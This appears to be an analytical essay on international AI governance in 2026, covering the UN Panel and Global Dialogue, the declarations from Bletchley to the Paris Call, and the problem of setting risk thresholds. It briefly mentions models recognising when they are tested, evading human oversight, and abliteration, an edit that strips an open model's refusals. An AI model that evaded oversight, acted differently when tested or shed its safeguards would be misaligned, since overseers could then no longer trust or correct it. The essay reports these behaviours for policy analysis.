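The claim to speak for developing countries is also open to doubt. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc that represents most of these countries at the UN. It regretted that the Assembly had to vote and called for a fair part in governing AI. But the two sides are closer on practical needs than the vote suggests. Kratsios offered developing countries finance and technical volunteers, and China urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". They mainly disagree about whether this help should come from the UN or from the country that sells the technology.

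### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, gave the UN Panel its largest audience of governments. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Guterres later said that 111 of these countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. For their officials, the Panel's presentation may have been the first detailed account of frontier risks from a source other than a company or a more powerful government.

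The UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the Dialogue exists to discuss cooperation and share good practice. The Dialogue's main result is a summary by the two co-chairs. The EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister, who spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth.

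The co-chairs' summary identifies four areas where views were converging, which the UN describes as follows:

- AI could do a lot for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
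- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The emphasis on capacity closely matches the Panel's finding that inequality in AI depends on countries' ability to influence its development as well as on access to it. But the Panel probably gave governments better arguments for a priority they already had. The organisers had spent six months collecting over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and governments had already ranked capacity-building first. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to do so, while most others put safety first.

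The Panel's central warning, that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, did not become one of the four areas. Risk appears only in general terms, as something to weigh against opportunity. Governments took up findings that supported their existing demands more readily than those that would have required them to restrain somebody, which is the clearest sign so far of how they filter an assessment.

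Governments may also have influenced the Panel. In November, it published its brief on capacity-building, the subject that China had asked it to prioritise and that governments had put first. If governments' interests shaped that choice, this would be a normal way to make an assessment relevant, and Watson and Gitay would probably approve. It would be a problem only if the Panel neglected subjects that its readers preferred to avoid.

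Some participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the Dialogue had been too abstract. Others considered it the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape the debate, and credited the Panel with widening the UN's discussion from capacity to safety and security. Both views seem fair, since getting safety onto the agenda of 163 delegations is an achievement but falls far short of agreement on what to do about it.

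### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the end of the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted them to develop it within a year, with credible and independent oversight.

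The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also help poorer countries put these into practice. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another's mistakes.

The next day, the UN chief told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice, that the Panel gives them all the same evidence, and that "we must use them to build effective cooperation" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

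The Panel's work was only one reason for Guterres's call. He had wanted global governance of AI before the Panel published anything, and in Bridgetown he also cited recent cyberattacks, technological outages and warnings from AI developers. He used the Panel's new brief to make the narrower point that countries should test AI systems in their own languages to find out where they are unsafe. The brief's influence is easier to trace here because the proposal follows directly from its finding.

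The assessments could supply much of the technical material for a framework, but governments would still have to decide which models to cover, who would inspect them, and what would happen to a developer that refused inspection. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted small states to be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. A scientific panel could tell governments whether such a cutoff would work, but not whether to grant small states that power.

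The political obstacles are larger. American support would matter more than any other country's because most leading developers are American, but the US government rejects global governance in principle. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Donald Trump brought AI executives together in September to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. Common testing methods may be the easiest place to start, because countries could agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on who should regulate it.

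Guterres cannot make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December. The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will use the Panel's first full annual report as its evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has authorised no meetings after that one. Negotiating a framework due in November 2027 would therefore require either a longer mandate for the Dialogue or another forum.

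## Trust, innovation and safety in the declarations

Any framework of the kind Guterres wants would build on what governments have already signed. Since 2023 they have issued five main declarations on AI, none of them legally binding. Four came from the summits that began with Bletchley, one from each. The fifth, the Paris Call, came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in November 2026.

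The emphasis changed a lot in those three years. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published in full, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The Paris Call returned to both subjects nine months later, but only nine governments signed it, compared with 90 in New Delhi.

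The table compares these three with the Seoul texts and the Paris statement of February 2025. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the Seoul texts, and the Prime Minister of Canada published the Paris statement. The last row is based on the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is the Paris Call under another title.

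| Declaration | Signatories | Stated goals | Scientific assessment | Commitment to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | AI that is safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | A shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier risks, and a research network to supply science for policymaking | None specific; countries build their own risk-based policies |
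| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' texts); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' text) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Two of the three texts name the Report | An intention to let such assessments "guide and align" policies, "where appropriate" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Six priorities, including access, trustworthy AI, innovation and sustainability | Names the planned UN Panel but not the Report | To set up the Panel, with nothing on using its findings |
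| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Sharing the benefits of AI, under seven headings | Names neither | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Safe adoption of AI that is secure, useful and widely available | Names neither; calls for common ways of testing models | None for assessments, but a promise to publish test results |

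Declarations with more signatories generally commit them to less. Only 11 signatories said what they would do with an assessment, while the New Delhi declaration, which has 92 signatories, does not mention one.

The list of signatories to the Paris Call is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Call mentions neither of the assessments Yoshua Bengio leads, but this is unlikely to reflect hostility to them, because his own nonprofit, LawZero, was among the first civil society signatories. The signatories may have wanted to concentrate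 on tests of particular models.

### Paragraph 2.2

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul Declaration, gives the Report its clearest role in policy. In paragraph 2.2, leaders affirmed their intention to "leverage and promote common scientific understandings" through assessments such as the Report, both to guide and align their policies and to enable safe, secure and trustworthy AI innovation.

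The leaders stated an intention, which is weaker than a commitment, and they set no date and assigned nobody to check whether they followed through. The words "such as" also mean that a government could use a different assessment. The UN Panel's reports would now qualify, although the Panel did not exist at the time.

The Report can guide governments' policies without aligning them. It guides a policy if the government takes its findings into account, but governments align their policies only by making them more similar. For example, if two governments read that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, one might require outside testing while the other funds research into better tests. The finding would have guided both policies without making them more alike.

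The phrase "where appropriate" lets each government decide when to take the Report into account. The leaders gave no criteria, so a government could set aside a finding because it was irrelevant, doubtful or inconvenient. But there was good reason to include a phrase like this, because governments bound to follow the Report would have had to base policy on its mistakes too, such as the 77% figure in the 2026 edition.

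The phrase "in line with our governance frameworks" follows the words on innovation and may limit only that purpose or the whole paragraph. On either reading, a country's existing laws and policies come first. The Report can help officials apply a framework but does not require anyone to change one. The signatories' frameworks ranged from the EU's binding AI Act to a reliance on existing laws and companies' promises, so the phrase also limits how far the signatories could align them.

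Given these qualifications, it is hard to name a government action that would clearly break paragraph 2.2. The United States signed it in May 2024 and later declined to back the 2026 edition of the Report. That was not a clear breach, because American officials could say they were using other common scientific work, or that using the Report was not appropriate.

The paragraph still has some value inside governments. A civil servant in Canberra or Ottawa who wants a new rule to reflect the Report's findings can cite a statement by the country's leader. Colleagues would find that harder to dismiss than a scientist's recommendation.

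The Report cannot easily serve the second purpose, enabling innovation. It does not cover the benefits of AI or how regulation affects the speed at which companies develop it. It can help innovation mainly by showing that a risk is small or that a cheap safeguard works, so that a government can avoid an unnecessary restriction. The evidence for such conclusions is often missing, as the Report acknowledges in the case of safeguards' effectiveness.

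The leaders in Seoul named safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated" goals, but did not list trust as a goal. Under inclusivity, ministers wrote about sharing the benefits of AI fairly, closing digital divides and helping developing countries design their own systems. They said inclusive development would foster "mutual trust". A summary that replaced inclusivity with trust would lose something important, since people can trust AI completely and still have no access to it. It would also hide a gap in the Report, which dropped its section on the global AI divide in 2026 and now leaves most of the inclusivity goal to the UN Panel.

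### The pledge on severe risks

A day after the leaders' statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more specific promise. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without adequate precautions, and to define the capabilities that could create those risks. Their examples were helping terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They had the "ambition" of developing proposals before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

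The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this more boldly, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had written only of proposals "for consideration" and had not said that the thresholds would be shared.

Researchers at the OECD, Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI later asked experts what thresholds should look like. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated up to 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

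The survey distinguished several types of threshold. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a maximum chance per year that a model contributes to a mass poisoning. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model needs particular precautions. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent might need stronger filters and better protection against theft. The ministers had asked for both types without explaining how to get from one to the other.

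Most experts agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should tell the public if its model crosses one. They disagreed about what else the company should do in that case, how to justify a particular threshold, and how many levels there should be. Schuett and colleagues warn that they did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was. The results came out in August 2025, six months after the ministers' deadline.

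At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, civil society, aviation and the nuclear industry. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's website, they discussed US regulators' limit of one in a billion per hour of flight for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar limit for AI, because there is little data on past incidents and people use the same model for so many purposes. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

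Choosing a unit would be difficult too. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion conversations would allow about one catastrophe a day. A limit of one per billion years of the model's use would be extremely strict. Engineers can relate flight hours to crashes fairly directly, but nobody has found an equally natural unit for a system that writes poems, controls computers and answers questions about chemistry.

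The Paris workshop ended with open questions about measurement, coordination and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The summit's declaration does not mention thresholds and merely notes the "voluntary commitments" that companies had made in Seoul.

Those commitments included publishing safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later reached 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had not published a framework. Also in November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, but noted that the thresholds were often implicit, so readers had to infer them from when a company planned to restrict access or delay a release.

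The published thresholds are also hard to compare. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out several companies' definitions of a dangerous hacking capability. Magic, a small developer, included in its definition a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover previously unknown flaws. Google's definition requires "sufficient uplift" for extra harm "at severe scale" but gives no number. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not specified a threshold. Testers could therefore establish that a model had crossed Magic's threshold but still disagree about whether it had crossed Google's.

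By January 2026, Jackson and colleagues had found no single authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds like those the ministers had wanted. A month later, Bengio and colleagues reported that companies' frameworks typically lacked the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described existing definitions as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Stanciuc reports that the Paris Call's signatories then promised a common framework for evaluating and managing risk but set no shared limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

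The ministers kept their pledge to work with others but did not produce the thresholds that the work was meant to deliver. More research would have helped, but it could not have set the thresholds by itself. Participants in the Paris workshop recognised that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which requires a value judgement. An assessment can report how reliably a test detects a capability and how much harm might follow, but ministers would still have had to choose the limit. Choosing a limit is much harder than planning to discuss one, because the limit might block a valuable product.

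### Why New Delhi left the assessments out

The New Delhi Declaration describes its own measures as optional unusually often, using the word "voluntary" ten times in a fairly short text. Its only paragraph on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", alongside technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The signatories also agreed that it was important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects", but did not mention either body already working on this. According to Dawn, 86 countries signed at first, and critics found the text too generic to protect the public.

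Fortune (2026) reports that leading AI companies endorsed two voluntary commitments at the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains that the first was to generate evidence for policymakers on jobs, skills and productivity. This could be valuable because companies have the best data on how people use their products. But it makes governments more dependent on the companies for evidence about the companies' own effects, and an independent assessment is supposed to reduce that dependence.

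One of several plausible explanations for the omissions is that the drafters wanted the United States to sign. It had refused to join the Paris statement a year earlier and rejects global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that its signature in New Delhi may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. American officials would have found it harder to accept a text that endorsed the UN Panel.

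A second explanation is that most signatories cared more about access to AI than about safety. Brookings links the shift away from safety to a widespread fear of being excluded by economic barriers, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs. A third is that India, as host, was promoting its AI industry and so had little reason to put warnings about AI in the closing statement. Time described the summit as being as much a trade fair and an advertisement for that industry as a diplomatic meeting.

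DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) offers the more modest explanation that the summits were never designed to produce binding standards. It argues that they have focused on practical results, such as the safety institute that came out of Bletchley. This helps explain the voluntary measures but not the silence about the assessments, because governments could have welcomed a report without binding themselves to anything, as they had in Seoul. DFRLab itself finds the absence of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue "particularly striking".

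The American explanation best fits the text's omission of the Panel. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members that same month. Many of the developing countries that wanted better access to AI supported the Panel, so their priorities do not explain the omission.

The American explanation is weaker for the Report, which had already disappeared from the Paris statement, a text the United States did not sign. France had widened the summit's focus to investment and economic opportunity, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says that organisers relegated discussion of the newly published Report to "a back room". The United Kingdom, the Report's sponsor, also refused to sign. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the UK thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security.

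India does not seem to have objected to the Report. Its technology minister wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, and Bengio presented the findings in New Delhi. Most likely, the hosts' interest in growth had pushed the Report out of the declarations by 2025, and the wish for an American signature then kept the UN Panel out as well. Only the negotiators' drafts could confirm this.

### From evidence to innovation

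Most of these texts rest on a hopeful theory that better evidence makes AI safer, safer AI earns people's trust, and people who trust AI adopt it faster, which encourages further innovation. If the theory is right, governments can have safety, trust and innovation at once, and assessing AI's risks is a way to speed up its adoption and development.

The declarations contain parts of this argument, but none contains all of it. At Bletchley, governments wanted to foster public trust and confidence in AI systems "to fully realise their potential". In Paris, they wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". In New Delhi, they called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and to maximising the benefits of AI. The Paris Call comes closest to a full statement. Its signatories want independent evaluation to create "the necessary trust among all stakeholders",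 so that more people and organisations will use AI.

None of the five texts cites a survey or an experiment to support this. The argument has three links, which are worth examining one at a time. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about a third of cases (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Evidence improves safety only if somebody acts on it. In the case of the Seoul pledge, ministers had a scientific report, an expert survey and a workshop, but still set no thresholds. Experts in the survey generally agreed that conflicts of interest could affect how people set thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed them. They also feared that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. More evidence does not remove this motive, and may strengthen it if crossing the threshold would be expensive.

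Anthropic's statement that its safety policy pushed it to build better filters is some evidence in the other direction. It deserves some caution because it is a company's account of its own behaviour. But it is a believable example of the link working, since the company had decided in advance how it would respond to a test result.

Safety earns trust only if people notice that a system has become safer, which is often difficult. The experienced programmers whom AI slowed down believed it had made them more productive, even though they used the tools directly and could see the results. A patient reading a machine translation in a language the doctor does not speak is much less likely to notice a mistake.

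Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. The experiment with warmer-sounding models tested their accuracy, not users' trust, but it showed that a developer could make a model more pleasant and less reliable at the same time. A user who judged such a model by its manner would overestimate its reliability.

Independent evaluation could help here by giving people better evidence than their own impressions, but the results would need to reach them in a form they could use. A hospital manager might read a published test report, while most people will probably learn the results from a news story or a label, if at all. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish results in a standard format, which would help specialists compare models but may mean little to anyone else.

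**Trust speeds adoption and innovation.** Governments as different as the Trump administration and the EU's members seem to accept this part of the theory, since Kratsios also said that a lack of public trust was limiting the use of AI. However, their agreement does not show that it is correct.

Some of the best-known cases of rapid AI adoption, such as students using it to cheat and people using "AI companion" apps, did not depend on a safety programme. People may use a product they do not fully trust because it is free, because their friends use it or because a mistake would do them little harm. The link between trust and adoption is likely to be stronger where mistakes have serious consequences and somebody has to answer for them, as in hospitals, banks and tax offices.

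If a survey found that people who trust AI use it more, this would not show that trust increases use, because using AI might have led them to trust it. Income, age and the quality of the available systems could also affect both. A better test would be to give some hospitals an independent evaluation of an AI tool earlier than others, and compare how many in each group adopted the tool and how well it worked. If the evaluation exposed a serious fault, the hospitals that received it first should adopt the tool less often, which would be a success for safety.

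The innovation part of the claim needs separate evidence, because more users do not automatically lead to better products. A company with many loyal customers might invest its revenue in research, or it might see little need to improve.

The Paris Call also links safety to innovation in a way that does not depend on public opinion. Its signatories want clear and predictable rules, including on who is responsible for large-scale damage, so that AI companies have legal certainty. A developer that knows which tests it must pass can plan an investment more easily than one that expects a sudden ban. This argument is probably easier to defend than the one about trust, but it requires governments to make the kind of specific decision they have avoided on thresholds.

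### Three meanings of trust

The theory sounds more convincing than it should partly because "trust" can mean several things. Public trust is people's willingness to rely on AI. Trust between states is a government's willingness to believe what another government tells it, for example about a test or an incident. An AI system is *trustworthy* if relying on it would be justified.

The declarations use "trust" in these senses without clearly distinguishing them. One sentence in the New Delhi text, for instance, refers to both "trustworthy" AI and "building trust". Yet a trustworthy system may be unpopular, and millions of people may rely on one that regularly misleads them. A government could try to increase public trust through advertising, but it would have to improve AI systems to make them more trustworthy. It would also need honest evidence about both good and bad systems to help people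 tell which ones deserve their trust.

Trust between states raises different problems. Suppose Canada tests a model and tells Norway that it found no dangerous capability. To trust that result, Norway has to know which version Canada tested, how much access the developer gave and whether the testers tried hard enough. The Paris Call gave an international network of testing bodies a role in making methods and results more comparable, which could answer some of these questions. It also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Governments tend to be secretive about such events, so agreeing on how to classify them would be a useful first step.

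Publishing a test result can affect these kinds of trust in opposite ways. If a British test found that a popular British model gave dangerous advice, and officials published the result promptly, people in Britain might trust AI less, but other governments would have a reason to trust British testing more. The model would become more trustworthy only if its developer then fixed it.

International assessments are better placed to help states than to reassure the public. Few people outside government and research will read a long technical report, but officials in different countries can use it as a common starting point. Distrust between states can still extend to the assessment itself. Ukraine, for example, withheld its vote on the UN Panel's membership because of the expert Russia had nominated.

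### When the goals conflict

In Seoul, governments described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated. They are, but the description leaves out that these goals sometimes compete, most obviously when a safety test delays a release.

Suppose an independent evaluation takes eight weeks, and users lose benefits worth 5 for each week of delay, or 40 in total. (The numbers are invented.) The model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a loss of 1,000. A test that catches 70% of such flaws in time for the developer to fix them prevents an average loss of 70, so it is worth the delay. If the test catches only 30%, it prevents an average loss of 30, and society would do better to release the model immediately or find a better test.

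An assessment could improve this calculation by reporting how often such tests miss real dangers. The Report already covers the tests' weaknesses. The UN Panel, whose mandate includes opportunities, could add evidence about what people lose while they wait. Neither kind of evidence would settle how to weigh, for example, patients who might have to wait for a screening tool against people in another country who might be harmed by a flaw in a model they would never have used.

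Safety and inclusivity conflict most clearly over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models give researchers and small companies in poorer countries access to systems they could not afford to build, and the New Delhi signatories praised open-source applications for helping AI spread. But users can also remove a model's safeguards, for example through *abliteration*, which edits the model's internal numerical values so that it stops refusing harmful requests. In the Paris Call, developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but did not explain how to do both.

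An assessment could narrow the disagreement by examining particular models, since governments that disagree about open models in general might agree about specific ones. Access may matter much more than the risk of misuse for a small model that adds little to what a search engine provides. The risk would weigh much more heavily for a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its release would be impossible to reverse.

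Shutdown mechanisms create another conflict. Developers who signed the Paris Call committed to being able to stop the models under their control, including during training. This is a sensible precaution against dangerous behavior by an AI system. But a hospital that relies on a model would lose it in a shutdown, perhaps without notice, and fear of this could make hospitals slower to adopt AI. Backup arrangements would reduce the problem at some cost, and evidence from past outages could help a government decide which services need them.

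Frank findings are harder for governments to accept because the people who commission an assessment often also want to promote AI. Critics can fairly object to an assessment's tone, as Seoighe did with the interim edition, but a government could use the same complaint to get rid of an unwelcome result. Softening a finding to protect public trust would leave people relying on an untrustworthy system, and would damage trust in future assessments once the problem became known.

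Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, without defining the term. This leaves room for governments to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing, such as a national champion's poor result on a safety test, along with plainly sensitive ones, such as instructions for breaking into a power station. Governments could avoid many later arguments by agreeing now to withhold only details that would help somebody cause harm, and to publish at least the overall result in every other case.

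The developers' promise to support outside testing is even looser. They will do so "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that dislikes a proposed test could probably refuse it without breaking its promise. This resembles paragraph 2.2, except that here the company whose product is being tested also decides what is appropriate.

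Assessments can be most useful by helping people judge how much to trust particular uses of AI. The UN Panel's findings on eye screening in India and on translation into Tigrinya give readers good reason to trust the first use more than the second, but no reason to trust medical AI as a whole more or less.
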